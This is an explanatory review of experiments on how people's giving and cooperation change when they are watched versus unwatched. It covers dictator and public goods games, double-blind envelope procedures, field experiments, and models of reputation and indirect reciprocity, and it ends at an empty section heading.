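# How people behave when watched and when unwatched: experiments on giving, cooperation and audiences

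## What being watched means and how its effect is measured

People often act differently when someone else can see what they do. Psychologists and economists have measured the difference since the 1890s. Early researchers studied how fast and accurately people worked when others were present. Later ones studied how much people give, how much they cooperate and whether they follow rules. Most of this later work concerns prosocial behaviour, which benefits others or a group and usually requires the person to give something up.

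The observation gap is how much more often, or how much more generously, people act prosocially when watched than when unwatched in the same situation. Suppose an office kitchen has a coffee machine, a price list and an unattended box for the money. Someone who comes in alone can leave without paying, and nobody will find out. If 30 of every 100 people pay when they are alone and 38 of every 100 pay when a colleague is in the room (the numbers are invented), the observation gap is 8 percentage points.

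Measuring the effect of being watched requires comparing behaviour with and without an audience in the same situation. People who fetch their coffee in company may be more sociable or better paid than people who fetch it alone, so a plain comparison of the two groups would mix the effect of company with those differences. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding at random who has an audience. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) pooled 134 results in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many separate studies, and about three quarters of those results came from experiments with random assignment. Even a good experiment, though, measures the difference between groups and not the effect on each person. If eight more people in a hundred pay in company than alone, there could be eight who pay only in company, or twelve who pay only in company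 and four who pay only when alone.

### Two games played for money

Conditions in a kitchen are hard to control, so much of the evidence comes from games with real money and very short rules. In the dictator game, one person decides how to split a sum with another, who cannot refuse the offer or retaliate. A dictator who receives £10 and gives away £3 keeps £7. A player who cared only about money would therefore keep all £10.

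*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a survey of more than a hundred such experiments, found that dictators gave away about 28% of the sum on average and that about 36% of them gave nothing. These figures imply that those who gave anything gave roughly 44%, which is not far from an even split. The average can therefore rise because more people give or because those who already give become more generous. Stefanie Northover, a psychologist writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, treats the amount given and the proportion who gave as separate outcomes, and an audience might change one without changing the other.

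In the public goods game, each member of a group may pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally among all members, whether or not they paid in. In the version in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, four players start with 20 units each and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6. If everyone pays in everything, the pot of 80 becomes 128 and each player ends with 32. If nobody pays in, each player ends with the original 20. But if three players pay in everything and the fourth keeps everything, the fourth ends with 44 and the other three with 24. Each unit paid in returns only 0.4 units to the player who paid it, so a player always earns more by keeping it, but the group as a whole earns less. The game measures cooperation, whereas the dictator game measures giving. It also has a larger audience, since three other players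 may learn what each one did.

### What an audience can learn

Being "watched" can involve things as different as a poster of a face, a number on a screen and a neighbour who knows your name. Observability is how much an audience can learn about who acted and what that person did. Bradley and colleagues sort experiments into three kinds by those two pieces of information.

Perceived observability is a feeling of being watched when nobody learns what the person did. An experimenter might produce it with a picture of eyes on the screen, or with a word task that puts people in a public frame of mind. With pseudo-observability, others see the behaviour but know the person only by an ID number. They can learn that player 14 gave £3 and follow player 14 from round to round, but they could not recognise player 14 afterwards. With overt observability, others can link the act to a name or a face,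 and the person knows this before choosing. Bradley and colleagues classed 49 of their results as perceived, 20 as pseudo and 60 as overt.

Bradley and colleagues' example of overt observability is Andreoni and Petrie (2004), *Public goods experiments without confidentiality*. They report that all the players saw one another's names, photographs and contributions. Andreoni's lecture slides, *Experimental Research in Public Goods, 2*, instead describe the design as revealing identity without revealing names. Either way, the players could recognise one another by face.

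Besides whether people are seen and identified, it matters whether the audience can respond to what they do. A player in a public goods game may see a partner keep everything and know who that partner is, but have no later move in which to respond. In another design, the same player has a second game with that partner and can retaliate. Bradley and colleagues speak of "decisions with consequences" when people expect their behaviour to influence how others treat them later in the experiment. By that definition, 110 of the 134 results came from decisions without consequences. However, the definition excludes consequences outside the experiment. A student whose classmates have just watched her keep the money may well expect them to bring it up afterwards, even if they cannot respond during the experiment.

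The effect of being watched also depends on who is watching and what they can see. In a 2021 experiment, *Does eye-tracking have an effect on economic behavior?*, groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game, some of them while a device recorded their eye movements. The players whose eyes were tracked contributed no differently from the rest. This is weak evidence against an effect of being watched, because the device recorded where people looked and gave the other players no new information about who had contributed.

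People may care about observers who can neither reward nor punish them because of social image, which is what others think of a person. Self-image is what people think of themselves, and it needs no audience. Someone who drops a coin into the honesty box in an empty kitchen still knows that he has paid. An experimenter can hide a choice from everyone except the person who makes it, so private giving may come from concern for the recipient or from a wish to feel like a decent person. The observation gap alone can't separate these two motives. It also can't show whether people who give more in public want admiration, fear retaliation or hope for indirect reciprocity, in which third parties who learn of a kindness are later kind to the giver.

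### From fishing reels to reputations

An audience effect is a change in behaviour caused by the belief that someone is watching or will find out. Research on it began with studies of speed. In 1898 the psychologist Norman Triplett reported in *The Dynamogenic Factors in Pacemaking and Competition* that cyclists rode faster behind a pacemaker, and faster still against rivals. Shelter from the wind could explain part of this, but Triplett suspected that "the bodily presence of another rider" also released energy. To rule out shelter as a cause, he had children turn fishing reels as fast as they could until a small flag had travelled 16 metres, sometimes alone and sometimes beside another child. Of the 40 children whose results he reported, 20 were faster in competition, 10 were slower and 10 hardly changed.

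That is weak evidence for a famous finding, and nobody repeated the experiment directly for more than a century. McHugh, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *A replication of Triplett's 'social facilitation experiment'*, built a new apparatus and tested 445 Irish schoolchildren. The children averaged 58.4 seconds alone and 55.0 seconds together. Practice explains some of the difference, because every child did the first timed run alone. On the second run, half the children were alone and half had company, all with the same amount of practice. Those alone averaged 58.1 seconds, and those with company averaged 56.7 seconds.

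By the 1920s psychologists called such effects social facilitation, but they had found that the presence of others improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others. In 1965 Robert Zajonc proposed an explanation for both results, which Seitchik, Brown and Harkins (2016), in *Social Facilitation*, credit with reviving the field. He proposed that the presence of others raises arousal, which strengthens whatever response comes most readily. That response is usually right on an easy or well-practised task, so people do better, and usually wrong on a hard one, so they do worse. Bond and Titus, in *Social facilitation* (1983), pooled 241 studies with nearly 24,000 participants. They found that the presence of others made people faster at simple tasks and slower at complex ones, as Zajonc had expected, but in the typical experiment it accounted for only 0.3% to 3% of the variation in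 performance.

Zajonc applied the same idea to cockroaches, which have no reputation to protect, so the effect might come from having company rather than from being watched. Cottrell, Sekerak and colleagues (1968), in *Social Facilitation of Dominant Responses by the Presence of an Audience*, tested this with 45 students. Each student learned ten nonsense words, saying some of them aloud 25 times and others only once or twice. The experimenter then flashed up words too briefly for anyone to read and asked which they were. The students were guessing, and they favoured the words they had practised most. A measure of this preference was 0.26 for students who sat alone and 0.49 for students with two attentive spectators. When the two people in those seats wore blindfolds, supposedly to adapt their eyes for another experiment, it was 0.29, which was not reliably different from the score for sitting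 alone.

In *Audience effects*, Hamilton and Lind (2016) rely on this result when they reserve the term "audience effect" for cases in which people are being observed or believe they are, and use "social facilitation" for the effects of mere company. This distinction may be too sharp. Cottrell and colleagues had fifteen students in each condition, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of the blindfolded pair, and Seitchik and colleagues conclude from later experiments that mere presence does have an effect of its own. Being watched usually adds to that effect, but some kinds of watching do not. In *Meta-Analysis of Social Presence Effects on Stroop Task Performance*, Garcia-Marques and Fernandes (2024) pooled 33 studies of a task in which people name the ink colour of words that spell other colours. Company reduced the interference from the words, and an attentive audience reduced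 it more than an inattentive one, but an audience that was there to evaluate them had no effect.

Arousal became a less useful explanation when researchers turned to giving. Hamilton and Lind point out that it is hard to say what would make one donation more "difficult" than another. Donors do, however, have an obvious reason to want to look generous, and in this newer sense an audience effect depends on what people believe others will think of them. Simply believing that someone is watching can be enough to produce the effect. In *Being watched* (Cañigueral and Hamilton, 2019), participants interacted with a video clip of a woman and were led to believe, in some cases, that she was on a live link and could see them. They tended to make more prosocial choices when they believed this.

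In the older research, participants described as "alone" often were not. Bond and Titus noted that the experimenter was in the room with the participant in 96 of their 241 studies, and visible to the participant in 52 of those. Leaving the room only partly solves the problem, since participants still know that somebody will read their results. Seitchik and colleagues reviewed 18 published experiments that an earlier reviewer had accepted as good tests of mere presence, and found only four in which participants had little reason to expect any evaluation. Studies of giving have the same problem. If the "unwatched" group suspects that the experimenter will know who gave what, the study is comparing a small audience with a larger one, and may underestimate the effect of being watched.

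### Reading the size of a gap

In the honesty box example, 30% of people pay when unwatched and 38% pay when watched by a colleague in the room. The simplest measure of the effect is the difference, 8 percentage points. The ratio, 38 divided by 30, is 1.27, so payment is 27% more common when people are watched.

The odds ratio compares the odds of paying in company with the odds of paying alone. The odds are the number of people who paid divided by the number who did not, which is 30/70, or 0.43, when people are alone and 38/62, or 0.61, in company. Dividing 0.61 by 0.43 gives an odds ratio of 1.43. Statisticians like this measure because counting non-payers instead of payers only inverts it, which is not true of the ordinary ratio. The rate of paying rose by only 27%, though readers often take 1.43 to mean "43% more likely to pay".

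| Invented example | Unwatched | Watched | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for coffee | 30% | 38% | 8 points | 1.27 | 1.43 |
| A rare act | 2% | 4% | 2 points | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| A common act | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 1.13 | 2.25 |

The rare act has the largest ratio and the smallest difference. Twice as many people helped, but 96 in 100 still did nothing. A ratio divides by the starting rate, so when that rate is very low, a few extra people can double it. For common acts, the ratio can hardly rise, because a rate of 80% cannot double, while the odds ratio grows large. Any ratio is easier to judge when the starting rate is given with it.

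Researchers who pool many studies need a common scale for results measured in coins, seconds or signatures. The correlation r measures how closely being watched is associated with acting prosocially, from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one (a negative r means that people do less when watched). The standardised difference d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the ordinary spread among individuals; g is d with a correction for small samples. In the honesty-box example, eight extra payers in a hundred correspond to an r of only about 0.08. For the Irish children, the overall gap of 3.4 seconds and a spread of nearly 13 seconds give a d of about 0.27. On the second run alone, which is the fairer comparison, d is only about 0.11.

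These figures are inexact because a different set of people would have given a slightly different result. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If the honesty-box rates came from 100 people who were alone and 100 who were with a colleague, the interval around the 8-point gap would run from about minus 5 to 21 points, so the colleague might have made no difference. With 1,000 people in each group, it would run from about 4 to 12 points.

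## Dictator games in which nobody can learn who gave what

In the early dictator games played for money, the two players never learned each other's names, but the experimenter knew what each person had given. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, the draft of a paper they published in 1994, suspected that this explained much of the giving. A student might not want to look greedy to a professor, or might hope for an invitation to the next paid experiment. They therefore devised a double-blind design, in which neither the other players nor the experimenter can link a choice to a person. (In medicine the same term means that neither doctor nor patient knows who received the real drug.)

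### The envelope procedure

Each session had 15 students in one room and 14 in another, and everyone received $5 for turning up. One student in the first room earned another $10 as the monitor, handling the envelopes so that the experimenter did not have to. The other 14 students in that room were the dictators.

The monitor had 14 unmarked envelopes. Twelve held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two held twenty blank slips and no money. The monitor called the dictators up one at a time and handed each an envelope. The dictator took it to the back of the room, opened it inside a large cardboard box and removed ten pieces of paper, in any mixture of bills and slips. To give away $2, for example, a dictator left two bills and eight slips in the envelope and pocketed eight bills and two slips. All the returned envelopes were therefore equally thick. The dictator sealed the envelope,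 dropped it into a return box and left. The monitor then took the box to the second room, opened one envelope for each student there, noted the contents on a sheet without names and gave them to the student.

The two envelopes without money protected each dictator's privacy in case everyone kept everything. If all 14 dictators had received money and kept it, the experimenter would have found only blank paper and known what each person had done. With two moneyless envelopes, any particular dictator might have had nothing to give. A recipient who got only slips also could not be sure that anyone had been greedy.

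According to Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, 23 of the 36 dictators in the double-blind game gave nothing (64%), three gave $4 or $5 (8%), and the average gift was 92 cents. In an earlier $10 game by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, in which the experimenter could see who gave what, only 21% gave nothing, about 20% gave $4 or more, and the average was $2.33. Accounts of the double-blind game disagree about its few generous dictators. The 1991 draft mentions two even splits and one "enigmatic" student who gave $9, but Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1999), in *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games*, a reply to critics, wrote that nobody gave half. The accounts differ over only two or three people, and in all of them more than 60% of dictators kept everything.

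### Removing the safeguards one at a time

The envelope procedure changed many things at once, so Hoffman, McCabe and Smith compared four versions in a 1996 paper to separate the effects of those changes. EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games*, a page in an online economics handbook, describes the four versions.

The first version used the full procedure. The second dropped the paid monitor and the two moneyless envelopes, so the experimenters could work out what each person had done only if everybody kept everything. In the third, dictators took their envelopes to a desk, where the experimenter opened them out of sight of the other students and recorded who had given what. In the fourth, dictators wrote their decision on a form and collected their money from the experimenter, who had just read it.

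Offers rose in that order, as Hoffman and colleagues had predicted. However, EconPort notes that the differences between individual versions were generally not statistically significant, so the results are evidence of a trend but not of an effect from any one safeguard. The monitor and the moneyless envelopes seem to have mattered little. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) report in *Dictator game giving* that the 41 dictators in the second version gave $1.05 on average, compared with 92 cents in the first. More than half of the 41 gave nothing, and at least three quarters gave $1 or less.

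Koch and Normann repeated the full procedure in England with £10 in coins, and with metal discs in place of paper slips. They posted the gifts to people chosen at random from telephone directories. Half of the dictators knew that the recipient would also get the instructions and so would understand what the dictator had done. The other half knew that the recipient would get only the money.

| Game | Dictators | Gave nothing | Gave 40% or 50% | Average gift |
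|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forsythe and colleagues, experimenter can see | 24 | 21% | about 20% | 23% |
| Hoffman and colleagues, full procedure | 36 | 64% | 8% | 9% |
| Hoffman and colleagues, no monitor or moneyless envelopes | 41 | more than half | at most a quarter | 11% |
| Koch and Normann, recipient gets instructions | 36 | 58% | 11% | 10% |
| Koch and Normann, recipient gets only the money | 36 | 64% | 8% | 9% |

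The level of hidden giving is therefore quite stable. Roughly four people in ten give, and recipients get about a tenth of the money. But Koch and Normann had no group whose choices the experimenter could see, so their replication can't show how much being observed changes giving.

### Why other laboratories found no gap

Bolton and colleagues ran both versions and found that hiding the choices did not reduce giving. In their ordinary game, students at Penn State sat in cubicles and chose one of six cards, each with a different division of $10. The experimenter then went round and paid them, and so saw every choice. In the hidden game, the students put the recipient's share in a small unmarked box and dropped the box into a common bin. The instructions were otherwise nearly the same. Giving was slightly higher in the hidden game.

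The two laboratories got fairly similar results when giving was hidden, but different results when the experimenter could see it, because about 56% of the Penn State students gave nothing even then. Bolton and colleagues think the wording of the instructions explains the difference. In Forsythe's instructions, the $10 had been "provisionally allocated" to each pair, which suggests that it belongs partly to the other person. The Penn State instructions described a "game" between "Player A" and "Player B", and the double-blind instructions described a private task with envelopes. Someone who reads that the money is half another person's may well give more of it away, whether or not the experimenter can see.

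Hoffman and colleagues' own data support this. In one of their games, a "seller" set a price that a "buyer" had to accept, which makes it a dictator game. Sellers who had not earned the role left the buyer $2.67 of the $10 on average. Those who earned it by scoring well in a quiz on current events left $1.25 on average. Only 4% of them left $4, and none left half. Earning the role reduced giving almost as much as the cardboard box did, even though the experimenter could see the prices.

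That does not quite settle the dispute in favour of wording. Bolton and colleagues finished their paper in April 1994, four years before it appeared in print, so they could not consider the staged experiment of 1996. Three of that experiment's four versions used the same envelopes of cash and changed mainly who could find out, which is the comparison Bolton and colleagues said was missing. Their own null result is also weaker than it looks. They had only 27 dictators in the ordinary game, and if more than half of a group already gives nothing in front of the experimenter, hiding the choices can't reduce giving by much.

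In *Big Experimenter Is Watching You! Anonymity and Prosocial Behavior in the Laboratory* (2011; journal version 2012), Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder changed only whether the experimenter could identify people. They complained that earlier studies had changed other procedures along with anonymity. They tested three of the games that economists most often use to study generosity and fairness, and found no significant effect in any of them. This is the best reason to think that the experimenter's knowledge has little effect by itself, and that much of the drop from $2.33 to 92 cents came from the instructions and the task.

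Elaborate secrecy may itself change behaviour. A student who opens an envelope inside a cardboard box may conclude that the experimenter expects people to keep the money, or may doubt that there is anyone in the second room. Norman Frohlich and colleagues raised doubts of this kind in 2001, in a paper subtitled *The costs of anonymity*. A dictator who thinks the recipient is imaginary has no reason to give, so suspicion would look like selfishness. Koch and Normann tried to prevent such suspicion. They chose the monitor by public ballot so that nobody would suspect a planted assistant, padded the envelopes to hide their contents, and had the monitor go with the experimenter to post the letters. They still got almost the same results as the original study, so doubts about a planted monitor can't be the main reason people gave so little.

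### People who did not know they were in an experiment

A dictator behind the cardboard box still knows that researchers will study the results. In 2013 Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer published an experiment in Las Vegas in which participants did not know they were being studied. *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016) describes how they staged it. A person waiting at a bus stop saw an assistant, posing as a stranger, turn away to take a phone call. A second assistant hurried past, pretended to find $20 in casino chips in his pocket, said he was late for the airport and gave the chips to the person waiting. In one version he added that the person could split them with the other man. The first assistant then came back, giving the person a chance to share.

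None of the 60 people gave him a chip. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, a blog post about the experiment, attributes all of the giving in these games to people knowing that they are in an experiment. However, zero out of 60 is still compatible with a true giving rate of about 5%.

Winking and Mizer also asked people at the same bus stops to play an openly announced dictator game with chips. In the procedure quoted by *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, an online discussion of the experiment, people divided the chips between an envelope marked "KEEP" and one marked "GIVE" while the researcher's back was turned, and added fake chips so that the two felt about the same. The researcher therefore did not know what each person had given, yet most people shared some of their chips. Unlike the 60, they had an envelope marked "GIVE" and knew that somebody was studying what they did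 with it.

So the Las Vegas result doesn't simply show what people do when no one is watching. The man at the bus stop would have seen any gift, and his presence did not make the 60 people generous. They also faced obstacles that a laboratory removes. Several people in the online discussion pointed out that sharing meant starting a conversation with a stranger, who had no more claim to the chips than anyone else in the street. In a laboratory, the recipient has come to the same session and the instructions identify him as the other player. The people at the bus stop also had only about 30 seconds before the researchers told them about the experiment.

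Stoop (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in the Dutch city of Tilburg. He put stamped, transparent envelopes through the letterboxes of 40 households, as if the post had misdelivered them. Each was addressed to a volunteer and visibly held two €5 notes and a thank-you card from the university. The householders could keep the money or forward the envelope, and about half forwarded it.

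Stoop then repeated the choice with people who knew they were in an experiment: 40 students in a laboratory, 40 ordinary citizens in a laboratory and 40 citizens who read the instructions at home. He told them he could count the envelopes that arrived but could not trace them to anyone. They too had to post or deliver the envelope themselves. The return rates did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.51), and the students' rate was within about five percentage points of the unaware householders'.

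With 40 people in each group, however, the difference between any two groups is uncertain by roughly 22 percentage points either way. Stoop calculates that he would have needed 1,296 people per group to detect a difference of five points reliably. His results are good evidence against a collapse like the one in Las Vegas, but they are compatible with a fairly large effect of knowing about the experiment. The abstract of the published version, Stoop (2013), is more careful than the draft, concluding only that "there are settings" in which students' behaviour in the laboratory predicts what the public does outside it.

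Ownership is the likeliest reason why nobody gave in Las Vegas but about half the envelopes in Tilburg were returned. Somebody had just given the chips to the person at the bus stop, so they were his. The envelope belonged to a named volunteer, and keeping it meant stealing another person's post, which people may refuse to do even if they would never share a windfall. Gurven and Winking, in *Collective Action in Action*, give another reason not to treat a dictator game as a general measure of generosity. Among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in lowland Bolivia, they found no reliable link between what people gave in such games and how much food they shared or contributed to a feast.

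### Why anyone gives when no one can know

About four in ten dictators still give money away from inside a cardboard box. They may be thinking of the recipient as an audience, someone who will open the envelope and form an opinion of the anonymous giver. Koch and Normann tested this with the recipients who got money in the post and no explanation. These recipients couldn't feel badly treated, because they didn't know there was £10 to divide. Yet 36% of dictators gave to them and 42% gave to recipients who got the instructions, a difference well within chance. Winking (2014) varied whether recipients would learn of gifts, of refusals to give, of both or of neither. Dictators who kept the money seemed to feel more shame when the recipient would know, but hiding refusals from recipients hardly changed what dictators gave.

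Some dictators may give because they came to the experiment expecting to do something, and giving is the only thing they can do. In *They Come to Play*, Carpenter, Liati and Vickery changed the double-blind game to remove most of the social reasons for giving, and participants gave just as much as before. Those who gave also tended to answer a questionnaire about attention deficit and hyperactivity differently from those who did not. According to *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017), Nicholas Bardsley and John List independently found that people offer significantly less if the rules also let them take money from the other player. So some of the giving in these games is probably an artefact of having only one thing to do. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since the amounts also depend on who the recipient is and where the money came from.

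#### Concern for others, or for a norm

Some dictators may give because they want the recipient to have more money. Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman found support for this in 1996, when dictators in an anonymous game gave more after learning that the recipient deserved help. But a person who cared only about the recipient's welfare would not give less because they could also take money, since an option they don't use leaves the recipient no better off.

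Bolton and colleagues had 25 dictators divide a separate dollar with each of ten people. Thirteen of the dictators gave different amounts to different recipients, mostly in no discernible pattern, although they knew nothing that could distinguish one recipient from another. Their total gifts were about the same as those of dictators who divided $10 with one person. They seem to have decided how much they could fairly keep and not to have cared much who got the rest. That is closer to following a norm about one's own share than to concern for any particular recipient.

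A norm would also explain why ownership matters so much. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* reports that when Todd Cherry and colleagues combined anonymity with high stakes and money the dictators had earned, 97% of dictators kept everything. Someone who thinks workers are entitled to their wages can keep the whole sum without violating a norm.

#### Self-image

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), built a model in which people give partly for what the gift reveals about them. In a simplified form, a person chooses the gift *a* that makes this sum as large as possible:

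*v*·*a* − *C*(*a*) + *x*·E(*v* | *a*)

Here *v* is how much the person really cares about giving, *C*(*a*) is the cost of the gift, and E(*v* | *a*) is what an observer would conclude about *v* after seeing the gift. The weight *x* grows as the act becomes more visible and as the person cares more about the observer's opinion. If other people were the only observers, *x* would be zero inside the cardboard box, and people would give only out of real concern. But Bénabou and Tirole point out that the observer can also be the giver at a later time. People remember what they did better than why they did it, and they judge their own character by what they did. On this view *x* is smaller in private but not zero.

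Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman (2008) told people that a charity would receive the same amount however much they gave, because the experimenters would contribute a dollar less for every dollar a participant gave. Participants still gave about a fifth of their money. They can't have been trying to increase the charity's income, unless they misunderstood the rules. They may have wanted to see themselves as donors, or enjoyed the act of giving, a feeling economists call "warm glow".

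#### A rule of thumb for a world with few secrets

Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby asked in 2011 whether evolution could produce people who are generous to strangers they will never meet again. In their computer simulations, agents had to guess from imperfect cues whether they would meet a partner again. Agents who cooperated even when the cues suggested a single meeting did well, because failing to help a partner they would meet again lost them much more than helping one they would not. To use invented numbers, suppose helping costs £1 and brings back £10 in later help if the two meet again. Helping then gains more than it loses on average whenever the chance of another meeting is above 10%, so an agent who is 85% sure of never seeing the partner again should still help.

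The simulations concern repeated meetings, but the same reasoning applies to being found out. If secrets often get out, and a reputation for meanness does people serious harm, it is sensible to behave as if somebody might learn of every choice. This explanation is compatible with concern for others, because evolution might have produced the rule by giving people sincere sympathy. In that case, the dictator in the cardboard box is thinking about the recipient, not about being found out. The theory has difficulty explaining why nobody gave at the bus stop, since a rule of caution should have applied in a public place where a stranger could see everything.

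#### Habits of signalling

Jillian Jordan and David Rand (2020) propose, more specifically, that people learn in daily life which acts make them look trustworthy and keep performing them when no one is there to impress. In their experiments, anonymous online participants learned that somebody had behaved selfishly, and could express outrage or pay to punish that person. Some participants could also share money with someone else, which is a more direct way to show that one can be trusted. Those who couldn't share expressed more outrage and punished more. People managing a reputation would be expected to do this, since punishing is stronger evidence of good character when a person has no other way to show it, but these participants had no reputation to manage. The result is ingenious, though applying it to giving is a fairly long step. If pictures of eyes really did raise anonymous gifts, that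 would fit the same account.

#### What would tell them apart

These four explanations predict much the same thing in an ordinary double-blind game, so more games of that kind won't separate them. Experimenters would have to change one feature of the game while keeping choices hidden. If people give out of concern for the recipient, their giving should depend on how much good the gift does, and they should give nothing if it does none. If they give to maintain their self-image, their giving should depend on how much the choice reveals to them about themselves. Such dictators would find it easier to keep the money if a computer sometimes overrode their decisions without telling anyone, including them.

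If people give in hidden games because they follow a rule of thumb that secrets may leak, they should gradually give less after playing many such games and being able to check that nothing has ever come out. People who give from sympathy or principle should carry on. To test for habits of signalling, researchers could offer a choice between two equally costly and equally useful gifts, one of which would impress an audience more if there were one. Concern for the recipient would not easily explain a preference for the impressive gift when nobody can see it, but self-image might, because a gift that impresses other people may also impress the giver. Jordan and Rand addressed this kind of problem by comparing people who tend to deliberate with people who rely on intuition. In the anonymous punishment experiments, the intuitive people reacted more to the opportunity to share, as they should if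 the reaction is a habit.

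## Helping games in which reputation follows a player only some of the time

In the dictator game with the cardboard box, givers know that nobody will ever connect them with their gifts. In ordinary life, others will hear about only some of the things people do, and people can often tell which. Helping games reproduce this mix in the laboratory. Players meet one partner after another, and for part of the game each new partner can see a record of the player's past choices. Experimenters can therefore compare how the same person behaves with and without a reputation to protect.

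The theory behind these games is indirect reciprocity, in which people who help others are later helped by third parties who learned what they did. The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term and thought that moral systems had developed from indirect reciprocity. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out when it could keep people helping one another.

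### When a reputation is worth its cost

In Nowak and Sigmund's model, players meet in random pairs, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. If the donor helps, his payoff falls by *c* and the recipient's rises by a larger amount, *b*. The two will almost certainly never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. In the simplest version, a player's score is good if he helped the last time he was a donor and bad if he refused. Some players, called discriminators, help everyone except those they know to have a bad score. Others, called defectors, never help. The chance that a donor knows the recipient's score is *q*.

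Suppose that everyone is a discriminator and one player considers refusing. Refusing saves *c*, but the bad score lasts until that player's next turn as a donor. Since each player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in any round, a long game gives him on average one turn as recipient before then. The donor he meets in that turn knows about the refusal with probability *q*, and if so withholds *b*. Refusing therefore loses *q* × *b* on average, and helping is the better choice when *qb* > *c*, or

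*q* > *c*/*b*

If helping costs 1 and is worth 4 to the recipient, helping is worthwhile only when *q*, the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score, is above 0.25. When donors know half of the scores, a player who helps pays 1 to protect an expected 2 in future help. When they know only a fifth, the expected help falls to 0.8, and the player would do better to refuse.

The game must also last long enough for reputation to be useful. The average number of rounds must exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). With the same costs and benefits, this threshold is less than two rounds if donors know every score, three if they know half and eleven if they know 30%.

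Even when both conditions hold, helping may not last. If discriminators are too rare at the start, defectors earn more and take over. And in a population where everyone helps, people who help indiscriminately do just as well as discriminators, so their numbers can grow by chance until defectors can exploit them. Nowak and Sigmund's simulations went through endless cycles of this kind. Cooperation in the simulations also depended on how widely each act was known. When about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each decision, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, but 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

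### When players know which acts will count

The model picks onlookers at random, so every act has the same *q*, and a donor cannot know whether later partners will learn of a particular act. Suppose instead that half of a player's encounters are seen by everyone and half by no one, and that the player knows which is which. The average *q* is 0.5, twice what the condition requires when *c* = 1 and *b* = 4, but a player who helps in private now loses 1 and gets nothing back.

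Suppose a player has ten encounters, five of them public, and others repay each public act of help with one later act of help. Each act takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 4. Someone who helps all ten times loses 10 points and gets back 20, a gain of 10. Someone who helps only in public loses 5 and gets back the same 20, a gain of 15. Both do better than a player who never helps, so reputation is still a good reason to help, but only in the five public encounters.

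The condition must therefore be applied to each encounter separately, using the chance that the act in that encounter will become known. Using the average can also wrongly rule out helping. If one encounter in ten is public, the average *q* is only 0.1, which is below the threshold, but helping in the public encounter still benefits the player. The average is appropriate only for a player who can't tell public encounters from private ones, like the agents in Delton and colleagues' simulations, who had only imperfect cues about whether they would meet a partner again.

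### Contributions after reputation stopped paying

In *Reputation helps solve the ‘tragedy of the commons’*, Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) tested whether people would behave better in one game to protect a reputation that could earn them money in another. At Hamburg University, 114 students played in groups of six under assumed names, each starting with DM 20. In a public goods round, each student decided whether to put DM 2.50 into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally among the six. A contributor got back only 83 pfennigs of that DM 2.50. In a helping round, each student could pay DM 2.50 to give another student DM 4, after seeing what that student had done in earlier rounds of both games.

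Ten groups alternated between the two games for 16 rounds, and their contributions to the pot started high and stayed high. Donors more often refused to help someone who had just kept his money in the public goods round, so keeping it could be expensive. The other nine groups played eight public goods rounds and then eight helping rounds. Their contributions declined over the first eight rounds, as they usually do in this game.

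All 19 groups then played four more public goods rounds. The experimenters told ten of the groups that there would be no more helping rounds, and told the other nine nothing. Contributions fell in the ten groups that knew their reputation could no longer earn them anything, and held up in the other nine. The abstract describes a quick drop "to zero", which is probably an exaggeration, because the scale on the graph of these results starts at 35%.

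The announcement made reputation worthless, but it also mentioned the end of the game, and people may contribute less when they think a game is nearly over. Milinski and his colleagues later also raised the possibility that keeping track of two games had overloaded the students, and that they became more calculating once they had only one to think about. They designed their next experiment to rule this out.

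### Two names for the same player

In *Strategic investment in reputation* (Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, 2004), 120 students in Bonn, Hamburg and Kiel again played in groups of six, but this time each student had two assumed names. Students used the first name in all the helping rounds and some of the public goods rounds, and other players could see what a student had done under it when they later decided whether to help that student. Students used the second name only in the remaining public goods rounds, and they knew that no donor would ever see what they had done under it.

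The experimenters could not tell who was behind either name. Each student picked a cable from a knotted bunch to connect the buttons on the desk to the computer, and afterwards the experimenters mixed up the cables in front of everyone. Contributing cost €1.25 and the pot doubled as before. After ten introductory rounds, half of the groups played ten public goods rounds under the name that carried a reputation and then five under the other name. The other groups used the names in the opposite order, so tiredness or experience could not explain a difference that appeared in both orders.

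In the first set of groups, students contributed in 63% of decisions under the name with a reputation and 44% under the other name. In the second set, the rates were 66% and 48%. Contributions therefore rose when students switched to the name with a reputation and fell when they switched away from it. None of these fifteen rounds was a helping round, but students did not know that in advance, and the expectation that a reputation might be useful later was enough to keep contributions up.

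The other five players still saw every contribution made under the second name, and could follow that name from one public goods round to the next, so the lower rates do not show what people do when unwatched. In the first section's terms, both conditions had pseudo-observability. They differed in whether a player's record would reach people who could reward it. Some students may have contributed under the second name to encourage the others to contribute too.

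Semmann and colleagues report average contributions for each group of six, not for each student. A fall of 19 percentage points could mean that about one student in five switched from always contributing to never contributing, or that nearly everyone contributed somewhat less often.

### Forty rounds with a record and forty without

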